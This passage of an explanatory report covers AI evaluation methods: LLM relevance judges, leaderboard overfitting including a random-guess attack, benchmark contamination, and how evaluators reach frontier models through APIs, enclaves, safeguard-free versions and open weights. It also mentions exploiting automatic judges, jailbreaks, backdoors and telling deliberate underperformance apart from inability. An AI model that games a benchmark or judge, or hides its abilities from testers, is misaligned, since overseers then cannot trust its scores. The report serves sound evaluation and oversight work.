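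The answers added up to $105 million, or $153 million after RTI extended them to organisations that had not replied. TREC had cost about $30 million, including participants' travel and fees. Discounted at 7% a year, these figures gave a return of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent.

These ratios look more precise than they are. Rowe and colleagues concede that people who had benefited from TREC were more likely to respond, and that the opening figure in such a bidding game can influence the final one. About $90 million of the $105 million came from private companies, which supplied only 28 respondents. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have built anything like TREC. The report's text puts the investment at $41.7 million, but its table adds up to $29.0 million. The lower number is probably right, since Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also give about $29 million. If the higher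 number were right, the return would be roughly 30% lower.

The technical evidence is more direct. Chris Buckley and colleagues tested successive versions of their search system, SMART, on the original 1992 collection and found average gains of 20% to 25% a year up to 1997. A formula from a TREC paper by William Cooper became the basis of the early web search engine Inktomi. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving search research, but told RTI that its influence on web search weakened after the early 2000s, when its collections didn't keep up with the web's growth. TREC cost less than $2.2 million in any single year, so even a much smaller benefit than RTI estimated would have justified it.

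### Language models as assessors

Much of that money pays for judging. Ian Soboroff, who manages TREC, has estimated that judging a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) says the agency tries to support human assessment for as many tracks as possible but cannot predict its resources that far ahead. A language model can label the same documents much faster and more cheaply.

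A large trial of relevance judgments by a language model took place in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The track scored the search step separately from the written answers. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay et al., 2024) compared NIST's fully human judgments of the search results with three procedures that used a language model to different degrees. Across 77 runs from 19 teams, the fully automatic judgments ranked the systems much as the human ones did. The model was more lenient than the assessors, and combining it with human work brought the rankings no closer to the fully human ones. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the automatic labels could replace human ones for comparing runs.

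Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz disputed this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They had entered a run designed to exploit an automatic judge, and it received an artificially high score. Two rankings that closely match on honest entries may not match once developers know which model will grade them.

Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2025) opposes the practice outright. The method is circular because search systems also judge whether a document answers a question. The model that writes the answer key is in effect another system being tested, with a guaranteed perfect score. A system that ranks documents with the same model will agree with the key, including its mistakes, and a better system will lose points wherever it avoids those mistakes. The two roles are close enough that *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026)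 studies models built to reorder search results as assessors.

Voorhees accepted a high correlation between rankings as proof that disagreement among human assessors did not matter. Defenders of model assessors can cite the same kind of evidence, but a language model may share its errors with every system built on it or trained on its output. The assessors of the 1990s had no connection with the systems they judged, so their errors were unlikely to favour any one of them. Adding more models may not help much, because Fröbe, Parry and colleagues found in 2025 that model assessors agree with one another more than with humans.

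Human judgments also have limits, since the 2019 collection can hardly distinguish the best systems from people. Researchers are trying to improve the automatic judges. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports gains from giving the model a fuller statement of what the searcher wants, much like the narratives in TREC's older topics. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines their tendency to rate documents too highly. There is a reasonable case for using automatic labels to roughly compare systems that do not use the judging model, but a weak one for using them to choose between the leading systems, which increasingly depend on language models.

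NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) introduced a track called AutoJudge, in which teams submit automatic judges that label runs from other tracks before the human judgments are available. The organisers then rank the judges by how well they match the human assessments and analyse where they fail. NIST therefore still has to pay human assessors for the judgments it uses to choose a cheaper replacement.

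## Why hidden test data gives trustworthy numbers

In both FRTE and TREC, nobody can use the answers to build a system. A public test set lacks this protection, and it loses value through contamination, which occurs when systems train on the test items, and repeated tuning. Developers who tune to a test may never train on its items, but they keep the changes that raise the score until the system fits those items better than the task. An evaluator guards against contamination by hiding the items, and against tuning by limiting how many scores it releases. The test must also be large enough, because a small one gives unreliable numbers even if it is secret.

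### Systems finished before anyone sees a score

Suppose an evaluator draws n test items at random and receives k systems, all finished in advance. Each system has a true error rate over all material of that kind, and a measured error rate on the n items. A standard result, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use as their starting point, limits the gap between the two. The chance that any of the k measured rates is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting that chance to d and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all k systems at once with probability 1 − d:

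largest deviation ≤ √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

For 100 systems and d = 0.05, ln(2k/d) is ln(4,000), or about 8.3. With 1,000 items the bound is √(8.3/2,000) = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. Other cases at the same confidence of 95% are:

| Systems (k) | Items (n) | Largest deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
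| 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.06 |

The number of systems, k, hardly matters because it appears inside a logarithm. An evaluator could score thousands of finished systems on one test set and still trust the results.

### Systems designed after seeing earlier scores

The bound no longer applies once a developer uses a score to design the next system, because that system then depends on the test items. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the work.

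Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no skill at the task. On a test with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, then answers each item as most of the kept sets did. Each kept set is right slightly more than half the time by luck, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the vote after 400 sets of guesses would score about 57%. The seven-point gain is false, because the attacker would still score 50% on fresh items. For 400 systems finished before any were scored, the bound on the false gain is only 3.5 points.

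In the worst case, the false gain is of order √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double it. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in terms of how much data an evaluator needs. The required test set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, m, if they are all fixed in advance, but in proportion to m if each question may depend on earlier answers and the evaluator reports plain averages.

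Evaluators can limit how often entrants submit, or give less information about each submission. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, limits submissions and rounds scores. It usually rounds to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack. In the 4,000-item example, the attack still works when scores are rounded to the nearest 1.6 points. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise repeats that best score. Random guesses then reveal very little, and the worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. However, an entrant with many accounts may get around the Ladder, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports an attack on it that works when the test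 set is small.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) goes further with a method called Thresholdout. If a result from the training data also holds on the hidden data, the developer learns only that it does. Otherwise the developer gets the hidden-data result with random noise added.

NIST relies on limiting how often developers can submit. Under FRTE's four-month rule, a developer could make at most about 30 submissions to a track in ten years. But NIST publishes detailed results for every algorithm.

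### Tuning did less damage than the theory allows

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether a decade of tuning had made two public image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, unreliable as tests. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran old and new models on them. Accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

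Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in scores to slightly harder images in the new tests rather than to overfitting. The models stayed in almost the same order. Overfitting should have hurt later models most, because their designers had the most scores to learn from, but those models lost less. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 to 1.7. The researchers could also recover nearly the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

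Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison, because it randomly splits each test set and shows entrants their scores on only one part until the competition ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 competitions, some with as many as 35,000 submissions. Even among the best entries, scores on the two parts typically differed by less than one percentage point. The exceptions had badly made splits or tiny test sets, one with 90 public items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

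Blum and Hardt's explanation is that developers who use the test only to check whether a new system clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. An attack like the vote among random guesses is possible, but people trying to solve the task do not usually work that way.

This evidence weakens the case for strict rationing on large tests. It is less reassuring about today's language model benchmarks, many of which have a few hundred items. It also has little bearing on contamination, because these competitors learned from separate training sets and did not have the test answers.

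### Contamination in language models

A language model learns from a large part of the web, so it may well have seen any benchmark published there. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways test items usually get into training data: crawlers copy the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions; developers fine-tune models on similar questions and answers; and some developers deliberately add test items to improve their rank. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricting access to the files may not be enough, because items can still arrive through collections that others have assembled or through another model's output.

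Outsiders can rarely search a leading model's training data, but the developers of Olmo 3 published theirs. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched all of the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample of the earlier web-scale data. It found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected the error.

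Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem in different words. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from the programming contest site CodeForces. The MBPP figure is not very surprising, since any large collection of code would probably include such basic exercises. The CodeForces figure is harder to explain this way. Developers filter their training data, but no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

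Finding a copy of a test in a model's training data does not show how much it raised the score. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this by inventing 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained one version of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another version on the rest, so for every task, one version had seen the answer and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and some of the gain remained when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger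 models gained more.

For closed models, the evidence is test material they can reproduce. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a set of 500 real software repairs that the company had helped create. A model with access to the answers prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some items. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

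Some benchmarks publish part of their items and hide the rest, and here the results conflict:

- On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, the public half gave scores between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher than the hidden half. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's, though with few models from each company.
- On *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 hidden ones.
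- On *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, public and hidden results for 47 model configurations correlated at about 0.97, with no visible inflation.

Contamination can raise public and hidden scores together, so a small gap between them is weaker evidence of a clean test than it looks. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded items from half of a reasoning benchmark, at a rate they judged realistic, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no natural duplicates of that benchmark in Olmo's data, so the experiment measures the possible effect of such exposure rather than an actual effect on Olmo. The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests the models had learned the style of the test more than the underlying skill.

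*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that hiding a test set closes only one of five routes to contamination. A model may also have read the documents the questions are based on, so a secret medical test written from published case reports is compromised from the start. It may have learned how an event turned out before being asked to predict it, or seen so many similar questions that it can answer by pattern. It may also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

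Face recognition testing avoids most of these problems. Few visa photographs are on the web, and software tested in FRTE cannot go online. Text questions about public knowledge have neither protection by default, and an evaluator who uses a closed model's API also has to send the questions to the developer.

### How large a test rare errors need

The bound for systems finished in advance is of little use for very rare errors. With 10 million comparisons, it allows a deviation of 0.06 percentage points, more than 600 times a false match rate of one in a million. Biometric testers use the "rule of 30". If a test produces at least 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide by A. J. Mansfield and J. L. Wayman, credits the rule to the speech researcher George Doddington.

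When errors are rare and independent, their number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about its square root. For 30 errors, that is 5.5, or 18%. A 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations each way, which is about 30%. So if a system makes 30 errors in 3,000 attempts, a rate of 1%, the 90% interval for the true error rate is about 0.7% to 1.3%.

A tester needs 30 million comparisons between different people to expect 30 errors at a false match rate of one in a million. Narrowing the margin from 30% to 10% takes 276 errors, or 276 million comparisons at that rate, according to a table presented by the NIST statistician Hari Iyer (2015). Iyer also warned that testers should fix the number of comparisons beforehand, not test until the thirtieth error appears. If no errors occur in N trials, a related "rule of 3" allows 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 3/N, so three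 million comparisons without a false match are just enough to support a claim of one in a million.

Both rules assume independent trials. Running 30 million comparisons would require 60 million people if each person could appear in only one. Comparing everyone with everyone else produces the same number from about 7,750 people, but someone with a very common-looking face then affects thousands of results. Mansfield and Wayman call the rules over-optimistic for this reason, though they still favour cross-comparison because it reduces uncertainty overall. NIST's border set, with more than a million travellers, is easily large enough to tolerate such problems.

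Tests of language models are tiny by comparison. A model must fail at least 6% of a 500-question benchmark to produce 30 errors. Measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000 to the same precision would take 30,000 questions, and writing them costs far more than pairing photographs that the government already holds.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't inspect hidden test items, so mistakes in them can last for years. Expert review before release may not catch them. Three experts independently reviewed every item in SWE-bench Verified before it was released. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct repairs. Those 82 or so tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed". Because the benchmark is public, anyone with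 the time could have done this audit, but only the evaluator can audit a hidden set. Outsiders even had to trust NIST's own estimate of the labelling errors in its mugshots.

Keeping the test data secret also doesn't stop the evaluator from changing the items or the pass mark. *AusClinBench* set a pass mark of 90% before any model was tested, then raised it to 95% after the results were in. Readers know this because the paper discloses it. An evaluator could reassure outsiders by publishing its pass mark in advance and a cryptographic hash of the items, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them.

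Hidden test data can also go out of date. Recht and colleagues noted that cars and mobile phones had changed considerably since the original image collections, so they chose pictures from the same period as the originals. The images in a face recognition test gradually become less like those from the cameras in use at borders, and a test of clinical policy becomes wrong when the policy changes. Users of a public test can point out that it is out of date, but users of a secret one may not know how old its items are.

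Replacing the items can also change the test's difficulty. A new test set built by carefully following ImageNet's procedure lowered scores by more than ten points. An evaluator that changes its data therefore has to run some of the same systems on both the old and new sets to tell whether lower scores come from a harder test or a worse system. NIST can do this as long as the compiled software it holds still runs.

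## Why developers cannot simply hand over a frontier model

Black-box submission works for face recognition because the software runs on NIST's machines, gives the same output for the same input and never changes. Closed frontier models meet none of these conditions, so public evaluators have had to find other ways to test them.

### Weights, hardware and the cost of a run

NIST has to decrypt a face recognition developer's package before it can run the software. With a language model, the decrypted package would include the weights. Anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it, and without the filters and monitoring on the developer's own service. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research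 agenda, describes the theft of model weights as a growing threat.

Some evaluators get the weights, but most work for the developer. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

NIST would also need different machines, because its face recognition tests run on ordinary server processors. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the evaluator would need 25 of them just to hold the weights. The software that serves the model to users is also proprietary. When Google tried to run even a small Gemini model using only open-source components, it found the engineering work too great for the project.

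Each run of a language model costs far more than a run of a face recognition algorithm. At NIST's time limits, a single processor core could make 30 million comparisons among about 7,750 faces in about four hours, enough to measure a false match rate of one in a million. Measuring a one-in-1,000 failure rate in a language model takes only 30,000 questions, but if the model writes 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question at $10 per million tokens, the full test costs $6,000. If the questions are replaced with long software tasks that use two million tokens each, the cost rises to $600,000. A developer can waive the charge, but then the evaluator depends on a favour from the company it is testing.

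### A product that keeps changing

A face recognition submission is one compiled library, whereas a frontier developer offers a service. Besides the model's weights, the service includes standing instructions, input and output filters, tools, memory, and rules that route some requests to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "configuration drift" for changes to these parts that make an earlier test out of date. A developer can relax a filter or give the model a new tool without changing the weights, and the service may become considerably more dangerous.

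Developers also keep many versions of a model at once, including research models, previews for business partners and versions adapted for one customer. An evaluator can test the public version accurately and still miss a riskier one that the company uses internally. Developers can also improve their scores by choosing among versions. Trask and colleagues cite research from 2025 which found that one leading developer had privately tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best result. NIST's limit of one face recognition submission every four months makes this kind of selection much slower.

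A fixed model can give different answers to the same question because it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 500 questions right. Its score on a single run then has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about two percentage points. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation but takes four times as much computation.

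Testers can remove the deliberate randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always chooses the most probable token, but the answers may still differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A difference this small can change which token is most probable, and the rest of a long answer may then differ too.

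*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why users see such differences, drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The reply to a test question can therefore depend on how busy the service is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of processors or the processor model significantly changed results at temperature zero. Higher-precision arithmetic reduces the problem, but an outside evaluator cannot choose the developer's settings. When NIST checks that outputs on the developer's machine are identical to those on its own, it could therefore reject a frontier model that is working normally.

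The developer can also replace the model during a test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that users have no guarantee that the model behind an API stays the same. Providers update it to improve safety, save money or suit new infrastructure, often without notice. For example, they may switch to a version with less precise weights because it is cheaper to run.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months and compared the token probabilities they returned. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not discuss the details, though Nebius AI said it made changes regularly. Not every provider reveals token probabilities, so the 2026 work looks only at the text of the replies.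 It finds prompts for which a tiny change in the model noticeably alters the mix of replies, and sends those prompts repeatedly. Either method can show an evaluator that something has changed, but not whether the model has become better at the task under test.

### Sending the questions to the developer

Because the model stays with its developer, the evaluator has to send its hidden questions there. In the face recognition tests, developers instead send their software to the evaluator, which runs it on the hidden photographs. Encryption protects the questions in transit, but the developer's server has to decrypt them before the model can answer. The developer could then store them, let its staff read them or include them in the next model's training data. It would also have the model's answers, which show where the model needs to improve.

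A careful evaluator may therefore have to retire each question after sending it to a closed model. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces the AILuminate safety benchmark, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed. A public evaluator that did the same would have to keep writing new questions, whereas NIST can reuse its mugshots for years.

Developers usually protect outsiders' prompts by agreeing in a contract not to log them or train on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, says that such contracts and "zero-logging" systems have long kept these prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues, who include Isaac, Messing and Lum, agree but warn that prompts could still leak into training by accident. Neither work describes a developer breaking such a promise. Both promote a technical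 alternative that runs on Google's cloud service, so Google has a commercial interest in finding contracts inadequate.

A contract gives the evaluator a legal claim if it discovers a breach and gives the developer's staff a clear rule to follow, but it does not let the evaluator check that the rule works. For example, a debugging tool might save prompts that the main system deletes, and nobody outside the company would know. The effect on later scores would also be hard to recognise. Singh needed two specially trained versions of a model to measure it. A government tester sees only one version, and its score may have risen because of a leak or because the model improved.

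Even with a ban on logging, a developer could recognise the evaluator's account and send its requests to a different version of the model. The contract can forbid this too, but the evaluator again has to trust the developer to comply.

### Public access and voluntary agreements

The simplest substitute is to buy access through the public API. The evaluator then learns how the service, including its filters, treated a customer on the days of the test. An evaluator that uses an ordinary account can be fairly confident that it is testing the ordinary product. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for reliable statistics. Because the API is public, any warning also comes after release.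 According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators had no better access than ordinary users at the end of 2025.

Governments have negotiated earlier access. On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, as well as research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had partnerships with the unit, which continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The unit then had arrangements with five American developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

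These agreements let CAISI find a dangerous capability while the developer can still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. But the model may change after the test, so the results may not apply to the released version.

The agreements are voluntary, and so is the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House completed in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). No one in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to act on CAISI's findings (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). The public also knows little about the terms. The Commerce Department removed the details of the May agreements from its website within a week of announcing them (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

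Political pressure can prevent a foreign evaluator from getting a model. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. By contrast, a face recognition company in any country can send its software to NIST without asking its own government first.

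### Versions with fewer safeguards

Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. They can switch off the filters that screen requests and replies, or supply a "helpful-only" version that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the public version refuses to explain how to attack a power station, a tester cannot tell whether it could have given a useful answer. A version that does not refuse gives a much better idea of what a criminal could get from the model after defeating its safeguards.

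Testers can also learn from the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Charnock and colleagues note that this text can help testers distinguish a refusal or unusually poor performance from real inability.

To find out how dangerous the public product is, an evaluator has to test it with its safeguards in place, as well as testing a version without them. The evaluator must also trust the developer that the two versions differ only in their safeguards. The developer takes a risk too, because a dishonest evaluator could use the unprotected version to plan an attack.

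### Models on government computers

A developer could install a model's weights in a secure government facility. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists at three national laboratories. The model was meant for scientific research rather than testing, but the plan suggests that a developer may release weights to a government site with suitable machines and strong enough security.

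Such an installation would give an evaluator back much of what black-box submission offers. Test questions, including classified ones about weapons, could stay inside the building. The evaluator could keep a version unchanged, repeat the test later, and control the batch size and other settings that affect the replies. However, the results would apply only to the installed version, which may soon differ from the one the public uses. The developer would also have to trust everyone with access to the machines.

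CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement does not specify whether any model weights move to government computers or stay on secure company-controlled servers. If the weights stay on a company's server, a classified connection hides the test questions from outsiders, but the company still receives them.

### Secure computation

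The other option is to bring the weights and the questions together in a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer, where neither side can see what the other supplied. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. Each chip also signs messages with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that it came from a genuine chip.

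Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use this:

- One of them rents a computer and starts the enclave. This gives it only one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
- As each layer of software loads, the system computes its cryptographic hash. The chip signs the list of hashes.
- Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public, either side can rebuild the software and work out the correct hashes itself.
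- The developer sends its weights and the evaluator its questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
- Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Either can black out secret parts, as long as the hidden code uses only approved functions that cannot send data out.
- Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they have agreed should get them.

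This is close to NIST's face recognition protocol, but with an enclave both sides have to trust the chip manufacturer and the company that owns the computer not to conspire against them, instead of trusting NIST.

UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this kind of computation, tried the idea in 2024. They used GPT-2, which anyone can download, and five rows from a public set of biology questions, so there were no secrets to protect. Once the model and the data were in the enclave, the evaluation took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The trial showed that UK AISI and Anthropic could approve each other's computations and get a result.

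In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop ways of testing AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards and best practices, but gives no results.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave on Google's cloud with a single H100. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it on unused AILuminate prompts about hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI staff judged the replies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, then ran its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The technical report gives no scores for the model,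 so the trial produced evidence only about the procedure.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts and replies. The technical report supports a weaker claim. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts, because some of Gemini's serving code was proprietary. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google, which developed the model and owned the computer, also ran the service that signed and verified the report on which software was running. The arrangement made an accidental leak much less likely than sending prompts through an API would, but the evaluators still had to trust Google.

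A larger model would need many connected chips, all of them protected. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a system ready for regular use has to protect the data at every stage, from when a prompt leaves the evaluator until the reply comes back. The computing overhead is under 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computation, which suggests that a public evaluator would need lawyers and security engineers as much as hardware.

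If all the checks worked, the evaluator could conclude that the score came from known software and that the developer had never seen the questions. It would still need separate evidence that the weights in the enclave were the ones customers use.

### How much access a rigorous test needs

An evaluator with any of these substitutes may still only be able to ask questions and read replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this is too little. They distinguished several kinds of access:

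| Access | What the evaluator can use | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to its own questions | Test sets and attacks that need only replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those values |
| De facto white-box | Any procedure run on the model, without copying the weights | Further training, study of internal mechanisms, much more efficient attacks |
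| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, plus copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, the developer's own results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a model accepts so many possible inputs that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) or a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). With white-box access, they can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures systematically. They can also train the model further to look for dormant abilities. The paper cites several experiments in which training a model on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of its safety training.

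In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, rejects the argument against black-box auditing. Mathbabe thinks an audit should decide whether a system harms people and engineers should find out why. Mathbabe also sees a conflict of interest when an auditor is paid to fix problems. Mathbabe's audits use all the available records of how a system has treated real people, so they do not rely on guesses about which inputs matter.

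NIST's face recognition tests support part of this reply, because they have given buyers trustworthy comparisons for years without examining how any algorithm works. But NIST knows what kind of photographs the software will receive, and mathbabe has records of past decisions. A model that nobody has used yet has no such records, and an evaluator worried about a rare but catastrophic ability cannot wait for them to accumulate. Black-box testing is therefore a reasonable way to compare how well models do a known task, but it provides only weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

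More recently, Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, proposed three levels of access depending on the situation. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. They suggest grey-box access when capabilities jump significantly, and white-box access when capabilities change radically or the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result. The proposal responds to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it in practical terms.

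Even modest extra access can make a test more precise. If a multiple-choice question takes a one-word answer, an evaluator with access to token probabilities can see how often the model would answer correctly, for example 70% of the time, without estimating this from repeated runs. The gain is smaller when the model reasons at length first, because the probabilities then depend on what it has just written. Developers have a reason to withhold token probabilities, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design.

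Charnock and colleagues recommend giving deeper access through special APIs so that the weights stay on the developer's servers. This reduces the risk of theft but does not keep the test questions secret. The enclave in the Gemini trial protected the questions, but the evaluators worked only from the model's replies. To keep its questions secret and have deep access, an evaluator needs either a copy of the model that it controls or an enclave that supports many more kinds of test.

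### Open-weight models

An agency can download an open-weight model and test it offline. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes and study or retrain the weights without asking permission. The developer need not know about the test. This gives the agency more access than NIST gets from a face recognition vendor, which hides its design in compiled code.

An agency can easily keep its questions secret when it tests an open-weight model. Trask and colleagues call such private testing trivial, but the agency still needs enough hardware to run the largest models, and it must choose a scaffold and repeat runs to average out random variation. Other people can remove the model's safeguards or train it further after release, so a test of the original weights does not cover every version in use.

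To benefit from a fixed version, the agency also has to run the model itself. If it rents access from a hosting company, it loses control of its test questions, and the company can alter the model. Of the 37 suspected changes in the four-month tracking study, 34 affected open-weight models.

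## What is being measured when the model can do almost anything

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has the access it needs, but it still has to decide what to measure. This was easy for face recognition, because everyone agreed that confusing two people was an error. A frontier model can draft a contract, find a software bug and plan a chemistry experiment, and there is no agreed measure that covers all three.

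### Defined and undefined quantities

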